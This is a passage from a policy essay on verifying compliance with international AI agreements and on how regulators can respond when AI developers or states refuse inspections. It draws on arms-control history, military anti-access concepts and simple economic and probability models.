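Inspectors can't count chips in a building they don't know about. Large data centres can be recognised from above by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site that used more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and they acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

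Electricity records could narrow the search. According to a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to visit. But 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100 chips use, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts. Inspectors would also need the electricity companies to hand over their records. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.

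These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Several hidden sites might also train one model together. Scher and Thiergart give a cluster of 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part. Twenty such clusters could reach even the 10²⁷ limit in about eight months if they worked as efficiently as a single site.

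Inspectors can find a hidden site more easily if they look for its chips before the chips get there. If states could trace every new chip, they would need to search thoroughly for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might report it. If each member of a team of 200 had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. A government would choose its most loyal engineers, so the real chances are probably lower, but large projects would still be harder to keep secret than small ones.

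Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as ready for use. They want the reports to be confidential and limited to narrow subjects, so that an engineer could reveal a forbidden training run without exposing everything else. They also discuss protecting whistleblowers from their own governments, which may be the hardest part, since telling a foreign inspector about a secret military project would normally be a crime. An agreement would have to make such reports legal in advance, and whistleblowers would need a safe way to leave the country if their government broke its word.

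Inspectors could interview several employees separately about the same project and compare their answers. This works only if some of them tell the truth or lie badly. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

### When a state refuses access

| Layer | What it can detect | Cooperation it needs | Available today? | If the state refuses access |
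|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Reports that don't match sales records or inspectors' counts | Honest reporting by the state | Yes | Stops |
| Tracing chip supply | New chips going to unregistered sites | Chipmakers and their governments | Partly | Continues for imported chips |
| Site inspections and cameras | Missing or extra chips at known sites | Entry | Yes | Stops |
| Workload checks | Forbidden training at known sites | Entry, and usually installed devices | Mostly not | Stops |
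| Satellites | Large undeclared sites | None | Yes | Continues |
| Intelligence agencies | Potentially any violation | None | Yes | Continues |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Free access to staff | Yes | Continues only with people abroad |
| Whistleblowers | Potentially any violation | Legal protection or a safe route abroad | Yes | Continues, at greater risk to them |

If a state refused inspections, other states could still watch its large data centers and track its chip imports, but they would struggle to learn what the chips were computing without help from spies or whistleblowers.

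In the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to deliberately conceal things to impede verification. An AI agreement could copy both promises to protect the remaining ways of checking compliance. An honest state would give up little by making these promises, and a breach, such as blinding a satellite, would itself be a warning. But they would work best for satellites, since no government would promise to leave foreign hackers and spies alone.

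States could also choose rules that need less access. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive verification. An equivalent AI agreement would ban only training runs so large that satellites could probably spot the data centre.

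The agreement should also specify how states will treat a refusal to be inspected. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could treat it as a sign of a violation, as they do with nuclear inspections, or define it as a violation in itself. The second option is safer because states can then respond without claiming, as they wrongly did with Iraq, to know what the refusing government is hiding.

### Secrets, weapons and the advantage of cheating

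Governments would object that inspectors could steal secrets, including a model's weights. The usual reply is managed access, which lets the host cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could still count chips, for example, with the screens covered.

Checking workloads reveals more confidential information, so researchers propose using devices with a single limited purpose. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme in which these devices collect evidence inside data centres, and a separate facility that both sides have checked analyses it without revealing the secrets it contains. Each government would still fear that the other had hidden something in the devices. Baker and colleagues would publish the chip designs and let both sides inspect them, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that a finished chip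 matches its published design.

Military data centres are harder to inspect because inspectors may learn about weapons and war plans, but exempting them means a government can carry out forbidden training there. The draft treaty allows more limited physical access at sensitive sites, which is a reasonable compromise if inspectors can still count the chips and limit how much data leaves the building. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine the weapons themselves, because a drone or missile doesn't carry enough chips to train a large model.

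The most serious objection is that an honest state could fall behind one that cheats. A government that completed a forbidden training run could copy the weights, and even a full inspection afterwards could not take the model away. The response to a violation therefore has to be quick, and the IAEA's board was slow to act on Iran. States could agree on consequences in advance, such as automatically stopping chip deliveries to a government that kept inspectors out for two weeks.

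Belfield proposes allowing chip exports only to countries whose AI rules an international agency has certified. This would give an importing country a strong reason to admit inspectors, at least until it has enough chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what response would be enough to deter a violation.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for such an agreement, are discussing AI but not inspections. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, which would be America's main source of leverage in an inspection agreement. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a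 channel for such alerts, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

An alert system needs much less trust than an inspection, because each government decides what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That might help them agree on what a useful test is, though it would not give either side access to the other's models.

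Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to examine weapons and military command systems. At the same gathering Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

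Neither the American nor the Chinese government is well prepared to run inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or negotiating with China about their risks. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake in the subject, and none has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models.

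American and Chinese researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), which also had European authors, discusses how to develop verification tools that both sides could trust. Earlier, in July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The two countries could begin with a joint trial in a small data centre that holds no valuable models. Engineers from each side could try to defeat the other's verification devices, and neither government would have to reveal a secret or accept a limit on its AI.

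## Do military ideas about denying access fit the oversight of AI?

Military ideas about denying access help a little in understanding resistance to AI oversight, but simpler ideas from economics and probability explain more about who refuses access and what a refusal means. A state that bars inspectors from its data centres seems to be doing what a weaker army does when it keeps a stronger one away from its coast. Military planners have studied that problem for decades under the names anti-access and area denial, but nobody seems to have published work applying these ideas to the oversight of AI developers.

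### What the military terms mean

American forces usually enter a distant war through a few large ports and airfields. Krepinevich, Watts and Work (2003), in *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge*, expected future enemies to threaten those places, because Iraq had lost badly after letting the United States assemble its forces nearby undisturbed. They defined anti-access as strategies that keep American forces from entering a theatre of operations. Missiles aimed at a distant airfield are an example. They defined area denial as operations that limit those forces' freedom of action within the area an enemy directly controls. Mines off a beach can do this.

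The US Defense Department's Joint Operational Access Concept of 2012 has similar definitions. It adds that anti-access measures usually have a longer range than area-denial measures, and that area denial is not meant to keep an opponent out. The two ideas therefore differ mainly in the defender's aim.

A state deters an attack by persuading the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) explains two ways of doing this, a distinction usually traced to *Deterrence and Defense* by the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961). In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens harm far greater than anything the attacker could gain. In deterrence by denial, the defender shows that the attack would probably fail, for instance by stationing enough troops to block an advance. Those troops are still useful if the attack comes anyway.

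Military writers soon merged anti-access and area denial into one acronym, A2/AD. LaGrone (2016) reports in *CNO Richardson* that it spread in the early 2000s, while Pentagon analysts were studying China's growing military power. In October 2016 the head of the US Navy, Admiral John Richardson, announced that the Navy would stop using the acronym on its own. In *Deconstructing A2AD*, Richardson complained that some people used it for a zone that ships could enter only at extreme peril, others for a family of technologies, and others for a strategy.

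Richardson gave four reasons for dropping the term. Fighting over access was as old as naval war. "Denial" was only what an enemy hoped to achieve, but people who saw red arcs around China or Iran on a map took it as a fact. The term encouraged commanders to plan from outside those arcs, although they could also fight from within. It also distracted them from newer, unsolved problems. He wanted officers to discuss particular weapons and places instead.

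His objection did not persuade the rest of the Defense Department, according to the naval strategist Sam Tangredi, who thought it had merit. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, who had co-written the 2003 study, kept using the term.

Richardson's warning against treating denial as a fact applies well to AI. A developer that turns an evaluator away has tried to deny access but may not succeed. French police searched X's Paris office after the company refused to hand over its algorithm, and the EU's cybersecurity agency eventually tested Mythos 5.

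### Denying access without territory

AI models have no territory, so military ideas about denying access are useful for AI oversight only if they still work without it. Alison Lawlor Russell, a political scientist, applied these ideas to computer networks in a paper for the *7th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2015), run by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCD COE) in Estonia. The paper describes how an attacker could cut a whole country off from cyberspace by damaging its cables, satellites and ground stations. Submarine cables carry about 95% of telecommunications traffic between continents, and many come ashore at small buildings with little or no protection.

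Russell had to change the concept in one respect. A fleet has to travel to where it will fight, but countries are already present throughout cyberspace, so an attacker must drive an opponent out before it can keep the opponent out. This is easiest against a country with few connections, such as North Korea, which lost its internet for nine and a half hours in December 2014 (Russell did not know the cause when she wrote). The United States has many more connections, and data automatically take another route when a cable fails. The world's cables have 100 to 150 faults a year, most of which cause little disruption.

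Her work shows that the concepts can apply outside a battlefield, but it still relies on physical bottlenecks, as does *Conclusions and Recommendations* (Russell, 2017), the final chapter of a later book. She also limits the concept to states and leaves the exclusion of individuals and groups from cyberspace to law enforcement. Nothing she describes closely resembles a company refusing to let a regulator test its model.

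Two of her points do carry over to AI. First, an evaluator already has some access to any model on public sale, so to shut the evaluator out completely, the developer would have to find and close its accounts. A restricted release, such as that of Mythos 5.1, keeps the evaluator out from the start. Second, an overseer that can also learn from public tests, whistleblowers and suppliers' records is harder to cut off than one that depends on a single agreement, much as a country with many cables is harder to isolate.

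### Where the comparison helps

In AI oversight, anti-access would mean keeping an overseer out, and area denial would mean limiting what an admitted overseer can do. Anthropic's decision to leave AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 resembles anti-access. OpenAI's list of approved interviewees resembles area denial, as do limits on what evaluators may publish.

Military planners also know that barriers work in layers, so removing one may achieve very little while the next remains. In 2003 the US Army wanted to be able to land a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. Krepinevich and colleagues warned that it would probably miss that deadline unless the Air Force first destroyed the enemy's air defences, within a day or two at most. An AI evaluator can have a similar problem. Working inside the company's offices is of limited use if employees won't say which records exist, and the records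 are of limited use if the evaluator can't publish what they show.

Delay can be as effective as refusal when the party seeking access needs it by a certain time. The United States spent months negotiating for bases to use against Iraq, although its plans depended on deploying overwhelming force quickly. The EU waited so long for access to Mythos 5 that Anthropic replaced the model in the meantime.

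A defender can also discourage entry by raising the losses an opponent expects. General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, said in 1996 that the mere threat of missile attacks might deter the United States and its partners from responding to aggression. Similarly, X's public accusations against two French researchers may have discouraged others from helping prosecutors, and evaluators may soften a report if they want to be invited back. The comparison is weaker here, though, because an evaluator that loses a client can still criticise the developer, and X may have sincerely believed the two researchers were biased.

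An evaluator that can reach a model only through a connection the developer provides is vulnerable in the same way as an army that depends on one airfield. Krepinevich and colleagues recommended forces that could arrive without large bases, spread out and avoid detection. The nearest equivalent for an evaluator is to test through ordinary customer accounts. Overseers can also exploit bottlenecks that developers depend on, such as the supply of advanced chips.

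The closest parallel in the 2003 study involves friendly governments rather than enemy missiles. In 1998 Saudi Arabia and Turkey refused to let the United States launch air strikes on Iraq from their territory. The next year Greece, a NATO ally, refused to let American forces use its bases for operations in the Balkans. Other hosts granted access but severely restricted what American forces could do. Washington had to bargain with these governments, much as AISI has to bargain with developers. Krepinevich and colleagues also describe "political access denial", in which an enemy uses alliances or threats to make neighbouring states keep the Americans out. The White House's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI resembles this, except that it was directed against an ally, Britain.

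Zilincik and Sweijs divide denial into four kinds according to when the defender acts. Their scheme covers more of the resistance to AI oversight than A2/AD does:

| When the defender acts | Their name for it | Possible counterpart in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the opponent has the means to attack | Capability elimination | Cutting a regulator's powers or budget |
| Before the opponent reaches its target | Operational paralysis | Drawing out the talks about access |
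| During the encounter | Tactical degradation | Withholding staff or records from evaluators |
| After the opponent has done damage | Strategic effect reduction | Redacting the evaluators' report |

The categories of anti-access and area denial don't obviously cover removing a regulator's powers or redacting a report. Zilincik and Sweijs define denial as frustrating an opponent's military power, so they might well object to their scheme being applied to AI oversight.

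Snyder's distinction becomes more useful if the overseer is doing the deterring. A regulator can threaten to punish a developer that cheats, or it can make cheating unlikely to succeed by using unannounced tests and logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Volkswagen paid billions for its defeat devices, but only after years of cheating. Routine road tests would have left it much less to gain from cheating. Like Snyder's troops, such tests are still useful if deterrence fails, because they can reveal the problem.

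### Where the comparison misleads

An army doesn't need permission to enter enemy territory, but an overseer usually needs a legal right or the developer's consent. An air force can bomb a radar station without needing anything more from the people who ran it, while an auditor who has forced a company to open its files still needs employees to explain them. Overseers also need to know which law gives them access, who can enforce it and how quickly, and military writing about access contains little about these questions.

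Unlike territory, models can also be copied. Soldiers who capture a hill take it from the enemy, but inspectors who examine one copy of a model leave it with the developer and may learn nothing about other copies. A developer also has more to fear from a brief visit than an army does, because a visitor might leave with a copy of the model.

Inspections often benefit both sides, whereas in most battles one side loses when the other enters an area. Developers have let AISI test models partly so that they could fix the flaws it found, and Chinese companies kept their American listings because Beijing let inspectors see their auditors' papers. Russell's conference paper leaves some room for this by adding deterrence by cooperation to denial and punishment, meaning that shared interests, norms and agreements can make an attack less attractive. But someone who starts from military ideas is likely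 to consider cooperation last.

The most harmful mistake would be to treat a lawful objection as an attack. xAI asked a court to decide when it sued California, while Iraq removed documents to conceal what it had a duty to declare. A military planner might still class both as denying access, because both kept information from an authority. A regulator that saw every appeal as hostile would punish companies for using their rights. The military comparison is also unfair to the overseer, because it makes the developer the defender and the inspector an invader, even when the inspector is enforcing a law that the developer accepted by entering the market.

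Nor does A2/AD cover a case like Volkswagen's, in which regulators had all the access they wanted and still got the wrong answer.

### When refusing pays

A company that cares only about money will refuse an inspection when:

gain from refusing > (probability of a penalty × size of the penalty) + expected lost business

The gain from resisting oversight might be a secret that stays secret, or a few months' head start on a competitor. An imaginary AI company with a turnover of €50 billion would face a maximum EU fine of 3%, or €1.5 billion. If it made a fifth of its sales in the EU, and the European Commission also took its models off the market there for three months whenever it fined the company, the company would lose another €2.5 billion in sales.

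| Probability that the Commission acts | Expected fine | Expected fine plus lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €150 million | €400 million |
| 25% | €375 million | €1 billion |
| 50% | €750 million | €2 billion |
| 90% | €1.35 billion | €3.6 billion |

If refusing is worth €500 million to the company, the fine alone will deter the company only if the chance of being fined is above one in three. With the sales ban added, a chance above one in eight is enough. The Commission can't raise the 3% limit by itself, but it can make a penalty more likely by acting consistently.

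The table probably overstates the deterrent. Regulators seldom impose the maximum penalty, and lost sales cost a company less than their full value because it also avoids some expenses. Delay also reduces what a penalty costs. For a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, a €1.5 billion fine due in three years is equivalent to paying about €1.13 billion today.

This calculation explains China's change of policy on audit inspections better than the military comparison does. China's legal barriers were still largely in place when Congress set a penalty for refusing inspections, so a planner who studied only those barriers would have missed the reason for the change.

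But the company also has to consider what will happen if it complies. Iraq had little reason to be open with inspectors when it expected sanctions to continue whatever it showed them. A developer that has broken the EU's AI Act may be in a similar position, because the same 3% limit on fines applies to obstructing an evaluation and to breaching the Act's main duties. If it lets the evaluators in, they may find evidence for a fine as large as the one it would risk by refusing. The Commission could encourage such companies to cooperate by promising a clear reduction in fines if they do.

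The calculation is less useful for governments, because a president who fears an air strike, or expects to lose power after a humiliating inspection, may refuse access almost regardless of the consequences.

### What a refusal suggests

When a developer refuses an inspection, the overseer has to judge whether it is violating a rule. Suppose that 20 of every 100 developers are violating a rule and that 90% of the violators refuse inspection. Compliant developers may also refuse, for instance to protect trade secrets. If 30% of them do, 18 violators and 24 compliant developers refuse, so the probability that a given refuser is a violator is 18 in 42, or about 43%.

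That is more than twice the original 20%, but most of the refusers have still done nothing wrong. If only 5% of compliant developers refuse, that makes 4 developers, and the probability that a refuser is a violator rises to 18 in 22, or about 82%. In general, if *c* is the share of compliant developers that refuse, the probability is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.8*c*). When *c* reaches 0.9, compliant developers refuse as often as violators, so the probability is back to 20% and a refusal is not evidence either way.

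These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI developers, but they illustrate why protecting secrets makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. If evaluators work in a secure room and the weights stay on the developer's servers, a compliant developer loses its best reason to refuse, while a violator still wants to hide the violation. Even if this protection persuaded some violators to cooperate, so that only 70% refused, the probability that a refusing developer was a violator would be 14 in 18, or about 78%.

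After French prosecutors offered X a confidential channel, secrecy was a much weaker explanation for its refusal to hand over its algorithm. The refusal still didn't prove that the algorithm was biased, because X also objected to the experts. Prosecutors could have learned more by offering different experts as well and seeing whether X still refused.

Penalties can also make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose the €50 billion company in the example is compliant and has secrets worth €300 million to protect. Considering only the fine, it would refuse an inspection if the probability of a penalty were 10% but not if it were 25%. A violator that stood to lose €1 billion from an inspection would refuse in both cases.

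Overseers can easily underestimate how many innocent parties refuse. American and British officials wrongly assumed that a disarmed government would not obstruct inspectors the way Iraq did. In the 43% case, a regulator that punished every refuser for the suspected violation would be wrong 24 times out of 42. It can avoid these errors by punishing the refusal itself, where the law allows, and using the suspicion only to decide whom to investigate further.

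Once violators know that overseers treat refusal as evidence, some will let inspectors in and try to deceive them. If only 40% of the 20 violators refuse, along with 5% of the 80 compliant developers, then 12 of the 88 developers that accept an inspection are violators. That is nearly 14%, compared with under 3% if 90% of violators refuse. An overseer that relies more on refusals as a warning therefore needs better inspections.

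### Why silence can reveal the worst

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately that, under certain conditions, a seller who says nothing about a product's quality reveals that the quality is poor. Their argument also applies to AI risk. Imagine ten developers whose models have risk scores from 1, the safest, to 10, the most dangerous. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. The regulator knows only that there is one model at each score.

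If no developer publishes its results, the regulator will treat each model as average, with a score of 5.5. That makes the models with scores of 1 to 5 look more dangerous than they are, so their developers publish. The average among the rest is then 8, which gives developers 6 and 7 a reason to publish. That raises the average to 9, so developer 8 publishes, followed by developer 9. Only the developer with the most dangerous model gains nothing by publishing, so the regulator can identify it by its silence.

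Secrecy changes the result because it makes disclosure costly. Suppose that proving a score exposes trade secrets, and that a developer considers this as bad as having the regulator add 2 points to its risk score. It will publish only if doing so improves its apparent score by more than 2. The process then stops early:

| Cost of disclosure | Developers that stay silent | Their average risk score |
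|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 8 |
| 1 point | 8, 9 and 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

If publishing loses a developer 2 points, developer 6 keeps quiet even though its model is only slightly riskier than average. When better protection for secrets reduces that loss, developers 6 and 7 publish, and silence becomes a sign of greater risk for the developers that still keep quiet.

Real developers don't meet all the conditions. One condition is that the regulator knows the developer has the information, but a company may not have tested for a particular danger. Virkkunen said AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company that expects a bad result might avoid running the test unless the law requires it.

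The argument also assumes that a developer can stay silent but can't lie. Volkswagen and Meta both published favourable results that did not apply to the product as people used it. If the regulator can't check results, a developer with a score of 9 could claim a 3, and the regulator could learn little from that claim or from other developers' silence.

Finally, the audience has to notice that a developer has withheld its test results and agree on which results are bad. A regulator may be alarmed by a model that is very good at breaking into computers, but some customers will want it for that reason. Others will never ask about safety tests, so a developer won't lose their business by withholding the results. Disclosure is therefore unlikely to spread through the market by itself, and a regulator that wants the results may have to require them.
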